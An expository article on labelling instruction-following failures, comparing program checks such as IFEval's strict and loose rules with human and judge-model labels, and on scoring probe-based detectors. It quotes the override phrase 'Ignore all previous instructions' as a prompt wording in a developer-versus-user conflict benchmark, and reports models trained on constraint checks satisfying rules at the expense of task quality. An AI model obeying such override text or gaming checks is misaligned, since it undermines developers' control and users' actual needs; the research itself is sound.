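# Program checks and human judgments as labels for when a language model overrides an instruction

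## What an override is, and why a detector needs labels

Developers train large language models to follow instructions, and the models usually do. An override occurs when a habit from training determines the response even though the user explicitly asked for something else. Researchers build detectors that try to predict overrides, often from the numbers inside the model. To test a detector, they need responses that already have labels, which are verdicts on whether each response is an override. A short program can supply the labels by checking the text of each response, or people can supply them by reading it and judging whether it serves the purpose of the instruction.

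*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) gives a simple example. A user asks a model for the capital of France and tells it not to use the word "Paris", but the model answers "Paris". It could have given an acceptable answer by writing "the city on the Seine" or admitting that it could not answer without the forbidden word.

### From the prompt to the label

The pull towards "Paris" comes from training. A model first learns from a huge body of text, in which the French capital is nearly always called Paris. Developers then train the model further on requests paired with good responses, so that it answers a request instead of merely continuing the text. This second stage, called instruction tuning, creates habits of its own. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and three Chinese universities, traces some of these habits to the annotators who write the example responses, because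 they keep to standard formats, correct facts and readable prose. A model tuned on their work tends to struggle when a user wants advice without bullet points, or a deliberately wrong answer.

A model's learned pattern is what it would tend to do in a given context without the instruction. Researchers can measure this for one-word answers. Rana asks the model the same question without the ban and adds up the probabilities of the target's various spellings ("Paris", "paris", "PARIS") as the complete first word of the answer. The higher that sum, the more often the model breaks the ban when the ban is in place.

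The prompt reaches the model as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The activations at the last token of the prompt already hold some information about the response, before the model has generated any of it. Ashok and May (2025) showed this in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* for several behaviours, including whether a response would follow a requested format, such as exactly three bullet points.

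A detector is any method that turns such information into a score for how likely an override is, before or during the response. Many detectors are probes, simple classifiers that a researcher trains on activations. The plainest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_D h_D

Here h₁ to h_D are the D activations at one token and one layer, and the weights w come from training. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study that applied the same method to true and false statements. Researchers ran a model on the statements and trained a linear classifier on its activations to separate the true from the false; activations from the middle layers worked best. A probe for overrides would give a high score when the activations resemble those that came before earlier overrides. A detector could also use a score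 that doesn't come from a probe, such as the probability that the model assigns to "Paris" just before it answers.

The model then writes its response, and only a finished response can be labeled, so the score comes before the evidence that would confirm or refute it.

Some systems depart from this order. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection*, built one that checks the completed response by reading the activations over it before the user receives it, when any violation is already in the text. (Their conflicts are between a developer's standing instructions and a user's request, which is a neighbouring problem.) *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that the internal features that predict a behaviour differ from those that indicate it has already happened. A good result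 on finished responses is therefore weak evidence that the same method could warn in advance.

Training a probe requires labels, even though a response can be labelled only after the model has written it. The builder runs the model on many prompts, stores the activations, labels each response and fits the probe's weights to the labels. The builder then tests the probe on labelled cases not used for fitting. A detector that needs no training still needs labelled test cases to show whether it finds overrides or just reacts to something that accompanies them, such as a long prompt. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which probes for success and failure before the model starts to write, checks for the effect of prompt length by comparing its probes with a predictor that uses only the number of words in the prompt.

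### Programs, people and judge models

A program label is the verdict of a deterministic program, either "followed" or "not followed". It is available only for a verifiable instruction, which is one that such a program can check from the response text. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists 25 types, including word limits, JSON output and forbidden words. Much of the later work on detectors used instructions from its benchmark, IFEval, or followed its design. For the Paris question, the program is a text search. Rana's version ignores capitalization and matches only whole words, so "paris." breaks the ban and "Parisian" does not.

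A human label is an annotator's judgment of whether the response achieved the instruction's purpose. Annotators can label responses even when nobody has written a program to check them. Zhou and colleagues mention "write with a funny tone" as an instruction without a clear standard, but a person can still judge whether a text is funny.

A judge model is a language model that gives the verdict in place of a person. Its label is best treated as an estimate of the human label, and the quality of that estimate varies a lot. In *Inverse IFEval*, the first judge agreed with expert-verified scores in 88% of cases, and choosing a judge and a prompt template for each type of instruction raised this to 98%. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) used GPT-5-Pro as a judge, with instructions to be strict. A manual review of 20 outputs found no clear violation in any of them, but the judge had failed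 ten. The sample is small, but it is enough to show that a judge model needs checking before its labels are used.

Even when a text search can find "Paris" at once, a detector could warn a developer early enough to step in before the model has written anything. But such cases are mainly useful for testing detectors. In a checkable conflict, a learned pattern clashes with an instruction that a program can verify, so labels take almost no effort to produce. Researchers can test a detector on these conflicts in the hope that it will also work on instructions that no program can check.

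### Three questions behind one label

A label for whether a model followed an instruction may record any of three things: whether the response met the stated constraint, whether it served the constraint's purpose, or, if something went wrong, whether a learned pattern was the cause.

Suppose that the user is writing a quiz clue for the French capital and does not want to give the name away. Some possible responses:

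| Response | Constraint met? | Purpose served? | Learned pattern the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | No | No | Very probably |
| "The city on the Seine" | Yes | Yes | Nothing went wrong |
| "The city where Parisians live" | Yes, on a whole-word search | No | Arguably |
| "Lyon" | Yes | No | Probably not |
| "Avoiding the word Paris: the city on the Seine" | No | Partly, since the user can cut the first half | Doubtful |

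"Lyon" passes the program's check but is useless as an answer. The last response fails the check, but the instruction clearly shaped it, and a lenient annotator might accept it. An annotator who didn't know about the quiz might also decide differently about the Parisians. People's labels vary partly because they have to infer the purpose when the prompt doesn't state it.

The gap between constraint and purpose also appears in experiments. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between a developer's instruction and a user's, and tried to make a model follow the developer by altering its activations. At one setting, their programs counted 27.6% of the responses as following the developer, but 98.3% of the responses were the same words repeated over and over. The team had to add a second, rule-based check for broken text to make its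 compliance figures meaningful.

The cause is harder to determine, because the response alone doesn't show it. "Paris" is an override only if the habit of answering "Paris" produced it. To find out, a researcher has to know what the model does without the ban, which Rana's comparison measures, and whether the model can obey such an instruction at all. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested this ability by giving each instruction without a rival, and all eight of their models complied in at least 94% of cases. Even with both facts, some doubt remains, because Rana also found failures in which the ban had made the forbidden word more likely, apparently by mentioning it.

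A program label therefore records whether the response met the constraint, and a human label, as defined above, records whether it served the purpose. Neither establishes what caused a failure, although the cause is what makes the failure an override. When a researcher reports that a detector "predicts overrides", it helps to know whether the labels recorded the constraint, the purpose or the cause.

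### How to score a detector

Take 1,000 responses, of which 100 are overrides and 900 are not, and assume for now that the labels are right. A detector gives each case a score, and its user picks a threshold above which to raise a flag. At some threshold the counts might be these:

| | Override | No override | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

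Sensitivity is the share of true overrides that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without an override that it flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. Even at this rate, more than half of the 170 flags are false, because cases without an override are nine times as common as overrides. With a lower threshold, the detector might flag 95 of the overrides but also raise, say, 270 false alarms.

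Because both rates change with the threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single figure that does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. In the example, there are 100 × 900 = 90,000 ways to pair an override with a non-override. If the override has the higher score in 81,000 of these pairs, the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. An AUROC of 0.90 does not mean that 90% of the flags are correct, and it does not determine how many false alarms a user would get.

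In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on program labels for five types of verifiable instruction, including forbidden words, and tested them on new tasks with the same types of instruction. For LLaMA-2-13B, an older model, the AUROC was 0.83 at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, 0.58 halfway through the response and 0.82 at its end. The probes predicted only whether the response would meet the stated constraint. Heo and colleagues did not sort the failures by cause, and some may have had nothing to do with a learned pattern.

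The choice of label can greatly change how well a detector appears to work. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of how models handle planted errors, scored probes on five models against two labels. When the label recorded whether an error was present, the AUROC was between 0.985 and 0.994. When it recorded whether the error would turn an otherwise correct answer into a wrong one, the AUROC at the same layers was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is no better than guessing. Someone who saw only the first result might well have used the probe to warn of failures. Labels matter in the same way for overrides, because both columns of the count table come from them. If a program and an annotator sort the 1,000 responses differently, the detector's sensitivity, false-alarm rate and AUROC can all change even though its scores stay the same.

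### Exact labels for few instructions, or looser labels for most

Programs can label many examples exactly, but only for a few kinds of instruction. People can judge nearly all kinds, though their labels are fewer and less uniform. Researchers disagree about which kind of label is more important for testing detectors.

Zhou and colleagues object to human evaluation because it is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and to judge models because the quality of the verdict depends on the judge. Heo and colleagues concede that complex instructions are more realistic, but they used simple, verifiable ones because they feared a judge model would introduce its own errors and biases. Programs can also label more responses than people can. Rana labelled 40,000 responses with one text search, and the benchmark of Balp-Straffon and colleagues has 114,800 prompts per model, more than any team of annotators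 is likely to read.

All 40,000 of Rana's labels concern bans on a single word, and the 114,800 prompts come from only 41 pairs of conflicting instructions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that very few instructions are fully verifiable. *Inverse IFEval* also covers counterfactual questions and instructions that change mid-conversation, but experts had to write the first questions, review the rest and calibrate the scoring to produce a set of 1,012. The dispute over labels would matter less if someone showed that a detector that works on banned words also works on a request to be tactful. Testing the detector only on checkable conflicts cannot show this, because someone has to judge whether a response is tactful.

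## The case for labels checked by a program

Two laboratories that run the same function on the same responses get the same labels, whereas two groups of annotators may not. With program labels, any difference between the laboratories' detector scores comes from the detectors, and anyone who doubts a label can read the rule behind it. This argument relies only on the program applying one known rule every time, so it holds even if people understand the instruction better.

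Checking by program also saves labeling time, which matters more as models improve. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 satisfied 95.9% of the prompts in IFEval. At that rate, a researcher who wants 600 failures to test a detector has to label nearly 15,000 responses. An annotator who spent one minute on each would need more than 240 hours. A program can do the same job in very little time and repeat it for the next model.

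### How IFEval turns instructions into checks

Zhou and colleagues published IFEval in November 2023. They chose its 25 instruction types because they thought these were easy to verify or common in real use. The types cover length, keywords, the language of the response, capital letters, punctuation, opening and closing phrases, and layouts such as bullet points or JSON. Most have a slot to fill, as in "at most {N} words". Each type has its own deterministic function, which for a word limit counts the words in the response and compares the total with N.

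The team built the prompts by appending one to three randomly chosen instructions to a simple request, such as "write an essay". They used a language model, guided by a few examples, to find and remove illogical combinations, then used one again to rephrase the remaining prompts. Without the rephrasing, a model might have scored well only because it handled one particular wording. They then checked and edited every prompt by hand, which left 541. People only need to do this work once, so testing another model requires no further human judgment.

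In some IFEval prompts, the instruction doesn't conflict with a learned pattern. In one, the user asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requests an answer in fewer than 487 words. The sample response has about a dozen words, and models have no learned tendency to write 487 words on such a question. A researcher who studies overrides can use IFEval's functions to check responses, but has to choose or write prompts in which the instruction goes against a learned pattern.

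### The strict rule and the loose rule

Under the strict rule, the function checks the response exactly as the model wrote it, which can produce a wrong verdict for trivial reasons. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the sentence in bold, its text contains extra asterisks, and a literal search doesn't find the required ending.

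The loose rule deals with such cases by checking several edited versions of the response:

followed_loose(r, i) = 1 if followed(t_k(r), i) = 1 for at least one k from 1 to 8

Here r is the response, i is the instruction, and t₁ to t₈ are the edits. The edits combine three operations: removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, removing the first line, and removing the last line. Removing a line gets rid of phrases such as "Sure, here it is:". The program can apply none, any one, any two or all three, which gives 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8 versions. Since the unedited response is one of the eight, the loose rule can change a verdict from "not followed" to "followed" but never the other way.

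A prompt passes only if the response follows every instruction in it. In 2023, GPT-4 passed 416 of 541 prompts (76.89%) under the strict rule and 429 (79.30%) under the loose one, a difference of 13. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, passed 43.07% and 46.95%, a difference of 21 prompts.

The strict and loose rules can give different labels to the quiz clue from the previous section. Suppose the model writes "Here is a clue that avoids the word Paris:" and puts an acceptable clue on the next line. The response breaks the ban under the strict rule and passes under the loose one. Annotators might also disagree about it, but they would rarely know which convention each of them had used. With a program, a researcher can report the results under both rules and show readers how much the choice of rule matters.

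The loose rule also produces errors. A response that exceeds a word limit can pass once the program has removed its first line, so Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict one. They admit, with edge cases like this in mind, that very few instructions are fully verifiable. This is a significant concession, because it means that the program checks exactly for a condition that only approximates the instruction.

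Still, researchers can find and repair a bad approximation. Balp-Straffon and colleagues audited the verifiers, or checking functions, for their 41 pairs of conflicting instructions by comparing the verdicts with the text of the responses. They changed 19 of the 41 over three rounds, accepting a change only if it made labels more accurate for conflicting instructions and no less accurate where a single instruction applied. Nearly half of the verifiers needed changes, which is a good reason not to trust a first draft. But a corrected program can relabel every stored response at once, whereas annotators who worked from a faulty guideline must reread the responses.

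### Why detector researchers chose these labels

Exact labels spared Heo and colleagues the errors of a judge model. The labels also suited the design of their data, which paired each of the five instruction types with the same 100 tasks, so a difference between two types can't come from one type having easier tasks.

Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2024) also used IFEval's functions in a companion study, *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, but for a slightly different reason. They were comparing ways to estimate how unsure a model is that it has followed an instruction, and unclear marking criteria would have added a second kind of uncertainty to the one they wanted to measure.

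Their results show why it can help to have a label that covers the constraint and nothing else. They asked LLaMA-2-chat-7B how confident it was, from 0 to 9, that its response followed the instruction. They then sorted the responses by the program's verdict and by GPT-4's rating of how well the response did the task:

| | High task quality | Low task quality |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction followed | 7.53 | 7.00 |
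| Instruction not followed | 7.42 | 6.64 |

The model was more confident in a good response that broke the instruction than in a poor one that followed it, so quality affected its confidence more than compliance did. The table covers only one model, and the quality ratings depend on GPT-4, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But if the labels had mixed compliance with quality, the model's stated confidence would have looked like a better detector of violations than it was, and that problem applies more generally.

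In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) argues that judge models struggle with the same long lists of constraints that the tested models fail to follow, so their verdicts become unreliable where failures are most common. She used only deterministic functions for her 369,753 checks, which covered 15 models and prompts with one to twelve constraints.

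A simple calculation supports her. Suppose a judge gives the right verdict on 98% of individual instructions, about the accuracy of the best-tuned judges in *Inverse IFEval*. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in twelve verdicts is 1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22%. A flawed program would have the same problem, but its errors usually come from a rule that somebody can correct.

### One conflict in four conditions

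Cheap labels also make it practical to run the comparisons needed to interpret a failure. In the benchmark of Balp-Straffon and colleagues, each of the 41 conflicts consists of two constraints that a response can't satisfy together, such as a bulleted list and a numbered one. Each constraint has a verifier. An instruction can reach the model through the system message, where a developer puts standing instructions, or through the user's message, and the team used four arrangements:

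| Condition | System message | User's message |
|---|---|---|
| System only | Use bullets | The task |
| User only | Empty | Use bullets, and the task |
| Opposed across channels | Use bullets | Use numbers, and the task |
| Opposed in one channel | Empty | Use bullets, use numbers, and the task |

The team ran every conflict in both directions, swapping the two constraints. For the condition with opposed channels, they combined five wordings of the system message with five of the user's, which ranged from a plain request to the command "Ignore all previous instructions". This gives 25 prompts per task, and the other three conditions add one each, for 28. The total is 41 conflicts × 2 directions × 50 tasks × 28 prompts = 114,800 prompts per model.

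The first two conditions confirm that a model can follow each constraint on its own, and they also help the researchers choose thresholds for the verifiers. For 27 of the conflicts, the verifier returns a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of capital letters, and the researchers need a threshold to turn that score into a verdict. When the prompt contains only one instruction, they know which verdict to expect in nearly every case, so they could look for a threshold that reproduced it.

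When the channels disagreed, the models followed the system message in between 10% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 96% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B's low rate might come from favouring one of the two constraints, or the place where it appears, rather than from giving system messages little weight. The last condition controls for this by putting the same two instructions in one message. Under the plainest wording, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction 29 percentage points less often than in that baseline, and Gemma-4-31B followed it 45 points more often. Two models showed almost no difference.

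These conflicts are between a developer and a user, but some also set an instruction against a learned pattern. One pair sets "write in all capital letters" against normal capitalization, and another sets words without vowels against normal spelling. Training favours the normal version in both. If the model doesn't follow the unusual instruction whether it comes from the developer or the user, habit is a more likely explanation than the source of the instruction. A study designed for overrides would add a fifth condition with no instruction, which would measure the learned pattern directly.

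### From a verdict to a violation rate

A model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. The same prompt can therefore produce a response that breaks the instruction and, on the next run, one that follows it. A single program label records one of these outcomes. If a researcher draws n responses and the program finds that m of them break the instruction, the violation rate is

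v = m / n

The fraction v of n responses that violate the instruction estimates the probability that the prompt leads to a violation. The standard error, the likely size of the chance error, is about √(v(1 − v)/n). If 6 of 20 responses are violations, the estimate is 30% with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. With 100 responses and the same violation rate, the standard error falls below 5 points.

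A prompt's violation rate matters because many detectors score the prompt before the model has written anything. If two prompts have true violation rates of 5% and 45%, and the model responds to each once, there is a 0.95 × 0.55 ≈ 52% chance that both responses follow the instruction and the prompts get the same label. A detector that correctly ranked the second prompt as riskier would then get no credit for it.

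Single draws also limit the AUROC. Suppose that half of the prompts have a violation rate of 20% and half have 80%, and that a detector always distinguishes the two groups. The riskier prompts produce 80% of the responses that break the instruction and 20% of those that follow it. The probability that a random violation comes from a riskier prompt and a random non-violation from a safer one is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Both come from the same kind of prompt with probability 0.32, and these ties count half. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, which is the highest possible for a detector that uses only the prompt. Comparing the detector's scores with violation rates instead would show that it separates the prompts perfectly.

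Dong and colleagues provide indirect evidence that a single response often doesn't show whether a model can pass a prompt. They let models answer each prompt several times and counted it as passed if a program found at least one acceptable response. Scores rose steeply with more attempts and levelled off at around 12, so models could evidently pass many of the prompts they had failed once.

Repeated draws do not help with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token and so should give the same response every time. Heo and colleagues could still have computed rates over groups of related prompts in both of their detector studies, as Balp-Straffon and colleagues did with 50 × 25 = 1,250 prompts with opposed channels for each direction of each conflict. Whether the rates come from repeated draws or groups of prompts, the method needs many more labels than a study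 with one response per prompt, and a program can produce the extra labels with very little extra work.

### Does a narrow set of instructions spoil the labels?

Critics can reply that this precision applies to a small and peculiar set of instructions. Developers have had years to train models on IFEval's 25 types, so a model may pass because it was trained on them. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench to test for this, with 58 new constraints and 300 prompts based on real users' requests that had not been publicly released. The constraints came partly from people who use language models and partly from the team, and annotators checked that each one made sense with its prompt.

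Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench, while many models scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had overfitted to the familiar constraints. The gap alone doesn't prove this, since the team deliberately included hard constraints, such as keeping two statements for every question. Their training experiments are more convincing. They trained a model on one range of values for constraints and tested it on another, such as sentence limits of 20 to 40 in training and 1 to 20 in testing. It did worse than a model trained on the same range as the test, so it had learned something narrower than how to obey a limit.

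Overfitting changes the sample of failures but doesn't make the labels wrong. A response with 180 words meets a limit of 200 whether or not the model has practised word limits, and IFBench also uses programs to check responses. But a detector tested only on IFEval's types will be tested on fewer failures than it would be with unfamiliar instructions, and perhaps different ones. In a heavily trained model, keeping to a familiar format may even have become part of the learned pattern. Researchers can write functions for new constraints, but this still leaves out instructions that are hard to check with a program. Pyatkin and colleagues kept only constraints that pair easily with a Python function, so the 58 they added in IFBench widen the range of checkable instructions but provide no evidence about other kinds.

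Their results also show that when developers use the checks as a reward in training, models tend to put the constraint ahead of the task. For example, a model asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word may follow that rule but give a worse recipe. This training raised one model's IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2%, but lowered its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general response quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. The program still measured the constraint correctly, but a pass had become weaker evidence of a useful response.

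The other challenge concerns wording. Dong and colleagues extended IFEval into IFEval++, which gives each of the 541 original prompts nine close variants. Three rephrase it, three add a harmless extra requirement, and three change a detail such as the word limit or the task. A model gets credit for a group only if it passes all ten prompts. Of the 46 models they tested, GPT-5 lost least and Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, lost most:

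| The model must pass | GPT-5 | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| The original prompt | 95.9% | 58.0% |
| The original and three rephrasings | 90.4% | 41.4% |
| The original and three with an extra requirement | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| The original and three with a changed detail | 88.7% | 34.2% |
| All ten | 78.4% | 22.2% |

The widely quoted drop of "up to 61.8%" is the relative fall from 58.0% to 22.2%. It does not mean that the small model failed 61.8% more of the reworded prompts, because passing all ten prompts in a group is harder than passing one, even if rewording has no effect on the average. If GPT-5 passed each prompt with an independent probability of 95.9%, it would pass all ten in 66% of groups. Its actual rate was 78.4%, which is higher because its failures cluster in certain groups.

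The drops do show that one prompt per instruction gives a poor picture of a model. In a pilot experiment, the team varied the word limits in 48 prompts from 50 to 800 in steps of ten, using "at least", "at most" and "around" for each limit, which produced 10,944 prompts. Small changes, such as from "at most 600" to "at most 610", could turn many of Qwen3-8B's passes into failures. Nearly identical prompts with different outcomes are useful for testing whether a detector responds to more than the topic. Hardly anyone could label this many responses by hand, but a program can check them with only the word limit changed.

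IFEval++ reveals one weakness in the labels, which is that a function can be deterministic and still fail to match the sentence in the prompt. Dong and colleagues used a language model to look for such mismatches in their new variants, and it caught 898 of 900 errors that they had planted. When they ran it on IFEval's original prompts, many of those it flagged were flawed or ambiguous, and the team corrected them before the main experiments. So a benchmark meant to avoid a judge model ended up using one, although it judged the prompts before testing and not the thousands of responses that followed.

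## The case for labels judged by people

Suppose a user gives a model a passage claiming that H.G. Wells wrote *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, asks who wrote the book according to the passage, and tells the model not to correct anything. The model replies that the passage names Wells, but that the real author was Arthur Conan Doyle. Its habit of stating correct facts has overridden the instruction, yet a program that searches the reply for "Wells" finds the expected answer. The program could also reject replies containing "Conan Doyle", but then the model might write "the passage is mistaken about this", and nobody can list every way of correcting a text. A person who reads the reply sees the correction at once.

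The question about Wells, from *Inverse IFEval*, illustrates the strongest argument for human labels. A program's consistency is useful only if its verdicts concern what the researcher wants to know. Many learned patterns affect what a response means without producing a particular string that a program can check for. If researchers label only the conflicts that a program can check, the test set will omit overrides caused by these patterns, and a detector that misses all of them can still get an excellent score.

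The argument also applies to some instructions about length and format. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ten titles of no more than eight words each. A program can easily count words, but it first has to work out which parts of the response are titles. In another example in the paper, the user wants every adjective that expresses a feeling in bold. A program can find the bold text, but it can't reliably tell which adjectives express feelings.

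A program check can also be too literal. One prompt in *Inverse IFEval* asks for descriptions of at least 23 high-protein foods and strictly forbids bullet points. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, answered with a numbered list. A search for bullet symbols would miss this, but the benchmark's error analysis counts the response as a failure, presumably because the user wanted prose. A programmer could extend the search to numbered lists, but probably only after reading a response like this one.

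### Eight inverted habits

*Inverse IFEval* reverses annotators' usual conventions to produce eight types of instruction. The table gives the number of questions of each type and two models' scores on the English half of the benchmark. OpenAI's o3-mini reasons in writing before it answers, while Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Instruct answers directly.

| Type | Questions | Example of the task | o3-mini | Qwen3-235B-Instruct |
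|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | 90 | A multiple-choice question with only wrong options | 63% | 35% |
| Intentional textual flaws | 86 | A set number of typos in each sentence | 79% | 36% |
| Code without comments | 198 | Working code with no comments | 86% | 85% |
| Counter-conventional formatting | 82 | Ten pieces of advice without a list or paragraph breaks | 62% | 22% |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | 186 | Ten easy questions, only five to be answered correctly | 94% | 22% |
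| Instructional induction | 154 | A familiar kind of problem with an unusual question | 59% | 47% |
| Mid-turn modification | 108 | Several requests, all but the last withdrawn | 83% | 59% |
| Counterfactual answering | 108 | An answer based only on a text that contains errors | 76% | 52% |

A program could check most code for comments, and the two models score almost the same on that type of instruction. They are 72 points apart on instructions to answer incorrectly on purpose. Someone who tested only the code would conclude that the models resist their training equally well. However, the formatting questions also show a large gap, and a program could check many of those, so part of the problem is testing too few kinds of instruction.

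Not all eight types produce overrides in the strict sense. In question correction, the user never tells the model to reject the options. One question describes a cup that weighs 150 grams when full of water and 100 grams after someone pours out two-thirds of the water. The empty cup weighs 75 grams, which is not among the four options. Claude 4 Opus worked this out, noticed that its answer was missing, and chose 45 grams as a "reasonable middle value". The habit of picking an option clearly won, but it displaced common sense and not an explicit instruction. (A search for "75" would have passed this response too.)

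Experts wrote part of the benchmark by hand, and each of their questions entered the seed set only if every reviewer judged it qualified. Language models then generated more questions from templates, starting with 20 candidates for each combination of type and subject. After automatic filtering, experts checked that each question was clear and belonged to its type, and tested its scoring criteria in pilot runs. Half of the final 1,012 questions are in Chinese and half in English.

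Judge models scored the responses. People checked the scores of two responses per question, but only to measure the judges' accuracy. The main results therefore use expert-reviewed questions and automatic scores, a combination that readers can easily mistake for human labelling.

On the English questions, overall scores ranged from 30% for Qwen3-30B-Instruct to 76% for OpenAI's o3 at its high setting. Question correction was especially hard. Of the eight models whose results the team plotted by type, five scored below 30% on it, while all eight scored above 68% on counterfactual answering. Qwen3-235B-Instruct ranked fifth on IFEval among the models compared, but outside the top ten on the inverted instructions. The models are from 2025 and the exact scores have surely dated, but the difference in ranking is still evidence that a model that follows ordinary checkable instructions well may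 not follow instructions that go against its habits.

These questions may be a poor way to study purpose. The team compares them to the items in an IQ test and doesn't claim that they have practical meaning. A user who wants exactly one typo in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third has no obvious purpose beyond the wording, so an annotator can judge only whether the response follows the wording. Even that can be difficult. Claude 4 Opus wrote "accidents and intersections" in its first sentence, which might be the required typo for "at intersections" or an ordinary slip. A spell-checker would miss it, and two careful readers could count it differently.

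### When the habit is a way of solving problems

Reasoning models write many intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them more opportunities to fall back on a habit. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tested this with ReasoningTrap, a set of 164 problems that closely resemble famous ones but differ in one condition. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A reasoning model treated this as "temporarily infertile" and calculated the usual Fibonacci sequence. Another puzzle states that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and the model treated the statement as a typo.

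The mathematical part began with 90 problems from AIME, an American school competition, and 130 from the hardest level of MATH500, a set of competition problems. GPT-4o-mini proposed five variants of each, 1,100 in total. o4-mini then removed variants that were contradictory, had no solution or kept the original answer, and a person with mathematical expertise reviewed the rest. This left 34 AIME variants and 50 MATH500 variants, fewer than 8% of the total. The other 80 items are variants of ten classic puzzles.

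Again, people checked the items but didn't label the responses. A program compared each mathematical answer with the correct one, and a language model assessed the answers to the puzzles, which are often whole sentences. A language model also read the first 15 paragraphs of the reasoning to decide whether the tested model had understood the changed condition. The main score uses only responses that passed this test:

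score = Σ pₖcₖ / Σ pₖ

Here pₖ is 1 if the model understood the condition in response k and 0 otherwise, and cₖ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If a model understood the condition in 80 of 100 responses and answered 40 of those 80 correctly, it scores 50%. The following scores compare the same models with reasoning turned off and on:

| Model | AIME variants, off / on | MATH500 variants, off / on | Puzzles, off / on |
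|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 46% / 24% | 55% / 27% | 74% / 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% / 50% | 57% / 56% | 70% / 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% / 57% | 42% / 40% | 80% / 66% |

Reasoning made Qwen3-235B much worse, but several of the other differences are too small to be meaningful with so few problems. In *Inverse IFEval*, however, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54% in English, while the version that answers directly scored 40%. These results may not conflict, because the tests involve different habits. A model can use the extra steps to check its format or count its typos, but it can also use them to reason its way back to a familiar solution.

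Jang and colleagues sorted the failures into three modes of "contamination" by the familiar solution. In interpretation overload, the model keeps reinterpreting a plain condition. In input distrust, it treats the input as containing a typing or translation error by the user. In partial instruction attention, it follows only some of the instructions, usually the last or most noticeable. A program that compares final answers labels all three "wrong", so somebody has to read the reasoning to tell them apart.

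The team automated part of this reading by converting each paragraph of reasoning, and the reference solutions to the original and altered problems, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They then calculated the contamination ratio, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution than to the altered one. Accuracy hardly changed up to a ratio of about 40% and fell sharply beyond that. But the method needs both reference solutions, which nobody has for an ordinary user's prompt.

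ReasoningTrap also complicates the claim that programs cannot check meaning. Comparing two numbers is as mechanical as searching for "Paris", and it works here because people and models had already selected problems for which the habitual answer is wrong. With enough work on each item, researchers can sometimes make it possible for a simple program to detect a hidden habit. It is much harder to see how they would do this for tact or tone.

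### From an instruction to a human label

Asking someone whether a model followed an instruction gives poor labels when the instruction has several parts, because one annotator may fail a response for a small slip that another forgives. Wen and colleagues used a more careful protocol to build IF-RewardBench, a test for judge models with 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 models. They recruited 22 annotators who had or were studying for a degree, and required them to complete a tutorial and pass an exam.

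The protocol starts with the instruction alone. A language model breaks the instruction into a checklist, unless its source already provides one, and annotators correct the checklist. For the request "Write a playful one-sentence clue for the French capital without giving the name away", a suitable checklist would have four items: the response is a clue for the French capital, it is one sentence long, its tone is playful, and it doesn't give the name away. Under the guidelines, a checklist should not leave out requirements, include vague, invented or wrongly paraphrased items, or keep items from earlier in a conversation that no longer apply. Each item has to make sense without the others.

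Two annotators then read the response separately, mark each item "followed" or "not followed", and give a brief reason. Suppose the response is "Parisians would be lost without this city". One annotator marks the last item "followed" because the name doesn't appear, and the other marks it "not followed" because "Parisians" reveals the city. Their reasons show that both read the response correctly but disagree about the instruction, which the verdicts alone would not show.

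An inspector reviews every response on which the annotators differ and about a third of those on which they agree. Checking some of the agreed labels is worthwhile because two people can make the same mistake. When the inspector finds a discrepancy, they relabel the item and discuss it with the annotators until they all agree. The team also revises its guidelines as such cases come up.

Some of the benchmark's labels come from scripts instead of people, because the team used a checking script whenever an instruction came with one. Even researchers who defend human verification evidently saw no advantage in having people do checks such as counting bullet points. The three source benchmarks that supplied scripts account for 218 of the 842 instructions, or about a quarter.

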